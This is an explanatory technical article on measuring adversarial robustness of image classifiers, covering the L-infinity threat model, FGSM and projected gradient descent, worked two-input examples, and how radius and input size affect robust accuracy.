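# Measuring adversarial robustness during training with projected gradient descent at a small L-infinity radius

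## What does robust accuracy within an L-infinity radius mean?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. They usually report the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and the share it still labels correctly after an algorithm has searched for a damaging alteration to each image that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The two shares can differ greatly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinary model that labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% of the altered ones.

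### Scores, margin and loss

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its weights θ. Its input x is also a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for 3,072 numbers in total. Image files store each value as an integer from 0 to 255, and most software divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class from x and predicts the class with the highest score.

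The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score among the others:

$$m(x,y) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the score of class j. A positive margin means a correct answer and a negative one means an error. Suppose a three-class model gives a photograph of a cat the scores 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. The margin is 1. If some change to the picture moves the scores to 3.2, 3.6 and 0, the margin drops to −0.4 and the answer becomes "dog".

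Training needs a smoother measure of error than right or wrong, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. For the cat picture, that probability falls from 0.72 to 0.39, and the loss rises from 0.33 to 0.93. Loss and margin mostly move together, but not always. When the model is wrong, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. With three or more classes, the loss can also exceed ln 2 when the model is right. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each, the loss is 0.92. An attack that aims only to raise the loss can therefore do so without changing the model's answer.

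The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers changes. In training, those numbers are the weights, which the algorithm adjusts to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 pixel values. The sign of each gradient component shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel value would raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, computes both kinds of gradient with modest computation.

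### Adversarial examples and the L-infinity box

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, though the change is too slight to affect what the input shows. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), which found such alterations for every network it studied. Many of them also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the effect to tiny changes in many input dimensions adding up to a large change in the output.

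When a score is a weighted sum of its inputs, changing every input by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, makes every change raise the score. The total increase is ε times the number of inputs times the average absolute weight. With 3,072 inputs and an ε of 8/255, that is about 96 times the average absolute weight, from changes that a viewer would hardly notice. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

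This explains why a limit on each coordinate separately is a natural one to study. The change added to the input is the perturbation, δ, and its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The radius ε caps that norm. Perturbed images must also remain valid images, so the set of allowed perturbations for an input x with d coordinates is

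$$S(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}$$

With a radius of 8/255, the most common setting for CIFAR-10, every pixel value may change by up to 8 grey levels out of 255. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, since grey levels stop at zero. Any number of values may change, and an attacker will normally change nearly all of them. The allowed images form a box around the original. Each edge of the box is short, but with up to 17 whole grey levels for each of 3,072 values, the box contains up to about 10^3780 different images.

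The box is a crude approximation of "changes that do not matter". Researchers pick the radius so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call threat models of this kind "highly limited" because real attackers need not respect a per-pixel cap. They still defend these threat models because, although robustness inside the box does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against those attacks too.

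### Clean accuracy and true robust accuracy

For a test set of N images with correct labels, clean accuracy is the share with a positive margin:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,m(x_i,y_i) > 0\,\right]$$

True robust accuracy asks for a positive margin at the worst point of the box:

$$\text{true robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\min_{\delta \in S(x_i)} m(x_i+\delta,\,y_i) > 0\,\right]$$

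The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The allowed perturbations include no change at all, so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Increasing ε only adds perturbations, so it can never raise true robust accuracy. Because robust accuracy depends on ε, the figure means little unless the radius is reported with it.

The minimum in that formula makes robust accuracy a much harsher test than accuracy under random noise. In an experiment on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues, a network still classified 51% of images correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. It classified none correctly after perturbations computed for that network, which had about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation. Random testing also misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a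 billion. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching such a failure.

### Why nobody computes the true figure

Finding the exact minimum over the box is computationally hard. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes linear, and finding the worst point is a routine calculation. But n units have up to 2^n on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method has a manageable worst-case running time as networks grow. Their test networks, for aircraft collision avoidance, had 300 units each.

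Even a rough estimate of the smallest damaging change can be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves this for a related norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate in that norm to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons. Nor does the difficulty of exact verification always depend on precise weight values. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that some networks stay hard on average even after random noise has disturbed every weight.

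Verifiers, programs that either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists, can settle many inputs despite the difficulty of the worst case. In a small box, a large share of the units stay on or stay off throughout, which rules out most of the on/off patterns. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used this to measure a handwritten-digit classifier exactly at a radius of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exist for the other 95.62%.

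On harder images the method still runs out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a run of a leading verifier on six small convolutional networks trained for provable robustness. With 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ended without an answer. On the worst of the six, a CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, the verifier proved robustness for 60.28% of test images and reached no verdict on another 14.33%, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The unfinished checks for this single set of weights would take more than 16 days if run one after another.

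### What an attack can prove

An attack searches the box around an input for a point that the network misclassifies. If it finds one, the input is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered image. If it finds none, that doesn't prove the input is robust, because the search may have missed such a point.

Robust accuracy under an attack is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that the attack fails to break. It is always an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Suppose a model mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 test images and an attack breaks 3,500 more. At most 55% of the images can be robust. A better attack that breaks 4,000 instead lowers the bound to 50%, even though the model has not changed. Running several attacks and counting an image as lost if any of them breaks it can only tighten the bound.

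Attacks sometimes miss adversarial examples, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard, which adds an unusual block to an older robust network, classified 71.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's fixed ensemble of four attacks. When evaluators added adversarial examples computed on the older network, its accuracy fell to 64.20%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench* that a poor choice of step size or number of steps is enough to make a model look more robust than it is.

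Proofs of safety give a bound from the other side, so that for any model

$$\text{provable} \;\le\; \text{true} \;\le\; \text{under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

The gap between the provable lower bound and the AutoAttack upper bound varies widely across models. For one five-layer network on the leaderboard, the provable figure is 32.24% and the AutoAttack figure is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. But this precision came with a low clean accuracy of 44.73%. For most models the provable bound is far too low to be informative, so Croce and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark.

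All these figures are based on a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can compute any gradient. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with an old rule of cryptography, that a defence should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works. A model that resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists attackers who know less. Someone measuring a model during its training can meet the assumption with no extra work, because they already have the weights.

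### From one number to a curve

An epoch is one pass of the training algorithm through the whole training set. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at some point along the way. Adversarial training is training on perturbed inputs that an attack produces against the current model, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put its aim into one formula:

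$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here L is the loss and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation with the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep that loss low. The exact maximum is impractical to compute, so trainers use the perturbation that an attack finds. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the sign of the input gradient and clips the result back into the box. On the leaderboard, their CIFAR-10 model has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the current top entry has 93.68% and 73.71%. Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary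 models of the same or a similar architecture and found that the adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average.

Robust accuracy can also change while clean accuracy stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in 2014 while training a digit classifier partly on adversarial examples. The error on clean validation images had levelled off but the error on adversarial ones had not, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. Running the same attack on a series of checkpoints gives a curve of robust accuracy over training. Each point on the curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the gap between the two is unknown and may differ between checkpoints. When the curve rises, fewer images may have adversarial examples within the radius, or the attack may have become worse at finding them, so a rise alone doesn't show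 that the model has become more robust.

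## How does projected gradient descent search for a perturbation?

PGD starts from the original image and searches the box for a damaging perturbation by taking many small steps. At each step, it treats the loss as linear in the input and solves exactly for the perturbation that would be worst under that approximation. The steps are small because a neural network's loss is close to linear only over short distances.

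### The best perturbation for a linear loss

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one entry $g_i$ for each input value. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The radius limits each coordinate separately, so the choice of one entry of δ leaves the others free, and the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full allowed size ε. It then equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$. The best perturbation, and the rise in loss that it causes, are therefore

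$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g), \qquad \sum_i g_i\,\delta^*_i = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The sign function turns each positive entry of a vector $g$ into +1 and each negative entry into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The L1 norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

Suppose g is (3, −1, 0.5) and the radius is 0.1. The best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, would be about (0.1, −0.033, 0.017). It would raise the loss by only 0.34, because it leaves most of the allowance in the last two coordinates unused. Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, gets the same answer from Hölder's inequality, which says the sum is at most the largest absolute entry of δ times the L1 norm of g. The sign perturbation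 reaches that bound, so no other perturbation in the box can raise the loss more.

The formula also shows that random noise is a weak test, because most of the terms $g_i\delta_i$ cancel when the signs are random. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) distinguish adversarial noise by the way its coordinates' effects add up. If all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image had the same size, the sign perturbation would change the loss about 55 times (roughly $\sqrt{3072}$) as much as a typical perturbation with random signs.

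In the same work, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected an earlier argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, which implied that the damage grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They accounted for the smaller starting weights that designers usually give units with more inputs. They proved that, before training starts, the L1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs for many standard architectures. Four times as many pixels would then double the rise in loss at a given radius. They found the same trend after training in their experiments.

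### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the linear solution directly to neural networks. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes one step of full radius:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

For a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the worst point in the box. The loss is curved, but it depends on the input only through one weighted sum, so its gradient has the same signs everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with a radius of 0.25. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) proves that FGSM is optimal for linear models and notes that PGD reduces to FGSM in that case. With more than two classes, even a linear model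 has a different worst corner of the box for each wrong class, and a single step may move toward the wrong corner.

The guarantee fails more seriously for neural networks. FGSM measures the slopes at the centre of the box and then jumps to a corner, but the slopes change along the way as ReLU units switch on and off. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255. It still classified 32.7% of test images correctly after FGSM, but only 3.5% after PGD.

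### From one step to many

The obvious fix is to take a short step, measure the slopes again, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method. They changed each pixel value by one grey level per step and used 10 steps for a radius of 8 grey levels. They compared the method with FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy under FGSM dropped by half at a radius of 2 grey levels, then stayed about the same up to 32. The iterative method fooled the classifier more often than FGSM at radii below 48 grey levels.

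Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point and treated the procedure as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\text{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon]}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)\Big)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and clip moves any value that lies outside the given range to the nearest end of it.

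The "descent" in the name is misleading because each step is meant to increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe the method as descent on the negative of the loss, which is equivalent. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, says that the literature uses the wrong name.

The search starts at $x^0$, a point drawn uniformly at random from the box. If it always started at the original image, every run would follow the same path, so repeating it would be useless. According to the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, models trained against attacks can also learn a loss that is nearly flat at the training images but steep close by, so a search that starts at the image gets misleading gradients.

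Each sign step solves the linear problem again in a small box of half-width α around the current point. Every coordinate with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount, α. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign step because it makes the step size easier to set, since α is in the same units as ε, whereas the size of the raw gradient varies between images and between models. The drawback is that the step ignores how much each coordinate matters. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) questions whether the sign is necessary, since attacks with a limit on Euclidean distance work well with raw gradients, but it acknowledges that sign steps remain the preferred choice for L-infinity attacks.

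**Clipping to the radius.** Several steps in the same direction would soon take the point outside the box. "Projected" means that the method moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For a box, this means clipping each coordinate separately. If a pixel value began at 100 and the radius is 8 grey levels, a step from 107 to 109 is clipped to 108.

**Clipping to the valid range.** A second clip keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The original image lies inside both ranges, so the order of the two clips doesn't matter, and Kurakin and colleagues write them as one formula. Short demonstration code sometimes omits the second clip. The tutorial chapter's code does so even though it attacks handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly pure black or pure white and can validly move in only one direction. Without this clip, an attack can succeed by using pixel values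 outside the valid range, and the accuracy it reports is then no longer an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### The full procedure

The inputs are a model with fixed weights, an image x with correct label y, a radius ε, a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of runs R.

```
 1.  If the model misclassifies x, report "already wrong" and stop.
 2.  Set best = x and best_loss = L(x, y).
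 3.  Repeat R times:
 4.      Set z = x + noise, each noise entry drawn uniformly from -ε to ε.
 5.      Clip every entry of z to the range 0 to 1.
 6.      Repeat T times:
 7.          Compute g, the gradient of L(z, y) with respect to z.
 8.          Set z = z + α · sign(g).
 9.          Clip every entry of z to within ε of the same entry of x.
10.          Clip every entry of z to the range 0 to 1.
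11.          If the model misclassifies z, report "broken", return z and stop.
12.          If L(z, y) > best_loss, set best = z and best_loss = L(z, y).
13.  Report "not broken" and return best.
```

Robust accuracy under the attack is the share of test images that end at line 13. With T = 20, this is PGD-20.

Line 11 tests every point on the path because one misclassified point is enough for the attack to succeed. Line 12 can't replace this test, since the model may still classify the point with the highest loss correctly. Stopping at the first success also saves a lot of computation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an ordinary ImageNet model at a radius of 4/255 and needed a median of three steps per image. They report that three widely used attack libraries run all T steps even after the attack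 has succeeded.

The best point in line 12 is useful when no perturbation has made the model misclassify the input. Adversarial training can use this point as the hardest example found, and a more careful search can resume from it with a smaller step.

### An example with two inputs

Take a two-class model whose input has just two values, both 0.5 to begin with, so the valid range never interferes. Let u and v be the changes to them, and suppose the margin is

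$$m(u,v) = 0.145 - u - 2v + 4\max(0,\; v-0.04)$$

The last term is a single ReLU unit that switches on once v exceeds 0.04. Raising u always lowers the margin. Raising v lowers the margin at a rate of 2 until the unit switches on, then raises it at the same rate. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which rises whenever the margin falls, so the attack can increase the loss by lowering the margin.

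At a radius of 0.1, the worst point is (0.1, 0.04), where u is as large as possible and v is exactly at the bend. The margin there is 0.145 − 0.1 − 0.08 = −0.035, so the model is not robust at this radius.

FGSM misses this. At the centre both slopes point towards larger values, so it jumps to (0.1, 0.1), where the margin is 0.145 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.085 and the answer is still correct. FGSM fails on this input at every radius. Its lowest margin is 0.025, at a radius of 0.04, and a larger radius only moves it further past the bend.

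PGD from the centre with a step of 0.025 goes as follows.

| Step | u | v | Margin | Next move in v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.145 | up |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.07 | up |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.035 | down |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.02 | up |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.015 | down |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | −0.005 | up |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.015 | down |

At step 2 the search has overshot the bend, but the new gradient has the opposite sign in v, so the search turns back. By step 4 it has found a perturbation that causes an error. A single step cannot make that correction, which is the main reason several steps work better than one.

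### Why a fixed step can go in circles

The table repeats from step 4 onwards. At step 5, u would go to 0.125 and the clip returns it to 0.1, while v keeps alternating between 0.05 and 0.025, on either side of the bend. The margin alternates between −0.015 and −0.005 and never reaches −0.035, however long the attack runs. Every move in v has length 0.025, so v can't equal 0.04 from this start.

Here the cycle is harmless because both points are errors, but at a radius of 0.07 cycling makes PGD miss an error. Starting from the centre, with a step of a quarter of the radius as before, PGD ends up alternating between margins of 0.005 and 0.02 and finds no error, although the point (0.07, 0.04) has a margin of −0.005. At a radius of 0.075, from step 4 on, the margin is −0.005 (an error) after an even number of steps and 0.0225 after an odd number. An implementation that tests only its final point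 would count the input as broken after 20 steps and robust after 21.

Random restarts help because each one shifts the points that the search can reach. At a radius of 0.07, a run of ten steps from a random start has a 2 in 7 chance of passing close enough to the bend to find an error, so at least one of ten such runs succeeds about 97% of the time. Shrinking the step also works. At a radius of 0.1, resuming the attack from (0.1, 0.05) with half the step size would move it to (0.1, 0.0375), where the margin is −0.03. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) use this idea in a version of PGD that halves the step when progress stalls and returns to the best point so far. They note that a fixed step doesn't guarantee convergence even on convex problems.

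Such cycles are common in real networks. Doldo and colleagues found many on the surface of the box, some of them longer than two steps, and suggest that the search is often heading toward a maximum outside the box. The weights are fixed and plain PGD has no memory, so the same point always leads to the same next point. Once the search returns to a point it has already visited, the remaining steps only repeat the cycle, so their version stops there. It needs up to 96% fewer steps than standard PGD and gives exactly the same robust accuracy. But the stopped run rules out errors only at the points it visited. As the input at radius 0.07 shows, an error can lie between the points of the cycle.

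Mądry and colleagues have some evidence that real loss surfaces are easier to search than this. For each of several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final points were far apart, but their losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. This makes it less likely that one run would miss a much worse perturbation that another would find. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there could still be isolated peaks that gradient steps never reach.

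### Why a small radius makes one step enough

At a radius of 0.03, the allowed square stops short of the bend at 0.04, so the margin is linear throughout the square. FGSM moves to (0.03, 0.03), where the margin is 0.145 − 0.03 − 0.06 = 0.055, the lowest in the square. PGD ends at the same corner. The next table compares the margins at four radii. The linear estimate is 0.145 − 3ε, where 0.145 is the margin at the centre and 3 = 1 + 2 is the L1 norm of its gradient there. PGD starts from the centre with a step of a quarter of the radius, and the table gives the lowest margin on its path.

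| Radius | Linear estimate | FGSM | PGD | Lowest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 0.05 | −0.005 | 0.035 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 0.07 | −0.065 | 0.055 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 0.10 | −0.155 | 0.085 | −0.015 | −0.035 |

The linear estimate also gives a rough value for the radius where the answer flips. Dividing the margin by the gradient's L1 norm gives 0.145/3, or about 0.048. The true radius is 0.065, because beyond the bend only u can lower the margin. Here the estimate makes the model look more fragile than it is. If a unit bent the margin downwards, the estimate would make the model look more robust than it is.

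Networks behave similarly. Fewer ReLU units can switch on or off within a smaller box, so the gradient at the centre stays accurate over a larger share of it. Mądry and colleagues observed that at small radii the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD.

How small the radius must be for a one-step attack to nearly match PGD depends on the model. One way to check is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. A value of 1 means that the two gradients have the same direction. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked alignment for a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images at 8/255. Within one epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and a gap opened between the losses FGSM and PGD could reach. The radius did not change, so a one-step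 attack that is nearly as good as PGD on one checkpoint may be useless on the next.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The attack described so far is untargeted. It pushes the loss for the correct label up and accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and pushes the loss for that label down, so the sign in the update becomes a minus:

$$x^{t'+1} = \text{clip}\big(x^{t'} - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t'},t))\big)$$

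Here t′ counts the steps and clip denotes both clipping operations. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for each image. ImageNet has many near-identical categories, so an untargeted attack may only make the model misclassify one breed of sled dog as another. Targeting the least likely class might instead make it misclassify a dog as an aeroplane.

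Robust accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, so the purpose of targeting specific classes is to search more thoroughly. An untargeted attack tends to move toward whichever wrong class is easiest to approach from the current point, even if another would be easier to reach. In a linear model with ten classes, each wrong class has its own worst corner of the box, so trying all nine corners is certain to find an error if one exists. Targeting each wrong class often helps with neural networks too, but it doesn't guarantee finding an error and can take up to nine times as much computation. On the handwritten-digit model of Mądry and colleagues, 40 steps of untargeted PGD left 93.2% accuracy and 40 steps of targeted PGD left 92.7%.

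### The loss is a choice

The update works with any loss L whose gradient the attacker can compute. The widely available attack library described in *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) uses cross-entropy by default, as do most PGD evaluations. This is convenient because the model has usually been trained on the same loss. But a correct answer can have a higher cross-entropy than a wrong one. In an example from Cevher's lecture, the correct answer has a loss of 1.35 and the wrong one 0.71, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select the correct answer.

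The most direct alternative is to maximize the negative of the margin, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. People often call this the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who used it in their own attack. Its weakness is that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes the loss but not the model's answers. Croce and Hein cancel the constant by dividing the loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR).

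No single loss gives the strongest attack on every model. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger than the margin loss on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, where 20 steps on cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8% and 30 steps on the margin reduced it to 46.8%. On some other models, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks to zero and the attack barely changes the input. Two robust accuracies measured at the same radius and with the same number of steps may therefore differ only because the attacks maximized different losses.

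## What counts as a small radius, and how is it chosen?

Whether a radius is small depends on the model. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to one grey level (1/255), which nobody would notice, an ordinary ImageNet network misclassifies almost every test image. An ordinary network trained to read house numbers still gets about four in five right, because its images lie farther from the nearest misclassified input.

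### The flip radius of an image

The flip radius of an image is the smallest ε at which the box around it contains a point that the model misclassifies. If the model already gets the image wrong, the flip radius is 0. True robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of test images whose flip radius is larger than ε. The flip radii of the test images determine robust accuracy at every radius.

Exact flip radii are as hard to compute as exact robust accuracy, but the linear estimate from the two-input example is a cheap substitute. It divides the margin by the L1 norm of its gradient:

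$$r(x) \approx \frac{m(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x m(x,y)\|_1}$$

If a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 5 and gradient entries that average 0.4 in absolute value, the gradient's L1 norm is 3,072 × 0.4, or about 1,229. The estimated flip radius is then 5/1,229 = 0.0041, or about 1/255. By this estimate, the image is robust at 0.5/255 but not at 2/255.

For a linear model with two classes, the estimate is exact if the limits on valid pixel values don't interfere, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. With more classes, the class with the second-highest score may not be the first to overtake the correct one. Suppose the runner-up in the example is 5 points behind and catches up at a radius of 0.0041. Another class is 8 points behind, but its gap has a gradient with an L1 norm of 2,500, so it catches up at 0.0032. A careful estimate therefore uses the smallest ratio of gap to gradient norm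 over all the wrong classes, which requires computing one gradient per class.

Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves the estimate unchanged, because the margin and its gradient are multiplied by the same factor. With scores ten times as large, the image above has a margin of 50 and a gradient L1 norm of about 12,290, and the ratio is still 0.0041. This matters during training, when scores often keep growing after the predictions have settled.

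Multiplying a model's scores by a positive constant can change the gradient of the loss without changing any prediction. In a two-class model with a margin of 1, multiplying the scores by ten shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy loss about 600-fold. A falling loss gradient is therefore not evidence that the flip radius is growing.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, compared the linear prediction with what attacks achieve on real networks. They took 42 pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) and trained a linear classifier on each to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. At a radius of 1/255, PGD lowered the margin of the median image by 1.23 times the predicted amount for a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The figure was 1.07 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 1.51 for DINO ViT-S/16, two vision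 transformers. For these three models, the linear estimate understated the drop by a factor of at most 1.51, which made them look more robust than they were.

On the same ResNet-50, a single step of the full radius achieved only 8% of the predicted drop in margin. The margin therefore curves sharply within a single grey level, and PGD got its large drop by reaching a different point in the box. A viewer can't see a change of 1/255, but that radius isn't small enough for one step to suffice on this network.

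### Why larger images are more fragile

ImageNet networks usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as CIFAR-10 images. To keep the same flip radius at the same margin, a network would need gradient entries 49 times smaller on average, so that their sum stays the same.

With the usual starting weights, the L1 norm instead grows sevenfold under the square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, so the flip radius in the example above drops from about 1/255 to about 0.15/255.

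Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256, copying neighbouring pixels so that the larger images held no extra information. For each size they trained networks with the same number of weights and several strengths of adversarial training. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. The L1 norm of the gradient followed the square-root rule, and the networks became more vulnerable to PGD at a radius of 0.08% of the pixel range, or 0.2/255, as the images grew. Stronger adversarial training weakened the effect of size and eventually removed it.

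Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that input size causes vulnerability. The networks in that experiment used batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each unit's values by their mean and spread over the current batch of images. When Galloway and colleagues removed it and penalised large weights instead, vulnerability no longer depended on input size. The two results are compatible, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that a strong enough constraint on the gradient removes this dependence. Fragility at large input sizes results from how people usually train networks, so anyone measuring an ordinary network should expect it.

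### Ordinary networks at one grey level

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, ran PGD at 1/255 on ordinarily trained networks for three datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. The table gives each network's robust accuracy with and without batch normalisation.

| Dataset | Network | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
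| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 1.79% | 0.55% |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 2.18% | 0.69% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 1.24% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 2.17% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 70.47% | 63.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 63.18% | 56.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 49.33% | 36.37% |
| SVHN | VGG11 | 83.20% | 77.50% |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 82.76% | 80.24% |

Clean accuracy ranged from 67% to 77% on ImageNet, from 90% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and from 95% to 96% on SVHN, so it explains little of the spread. Input size can't be the whole explanation either, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN images both have 3,072 values, yet SVHN networks kept far more of their accuracy. ImageNet also has many near-identical classes, so more classes score close to the correct one. Removing batch normalisation helped in every row, but no ImageNet network exceeded 2.2%.

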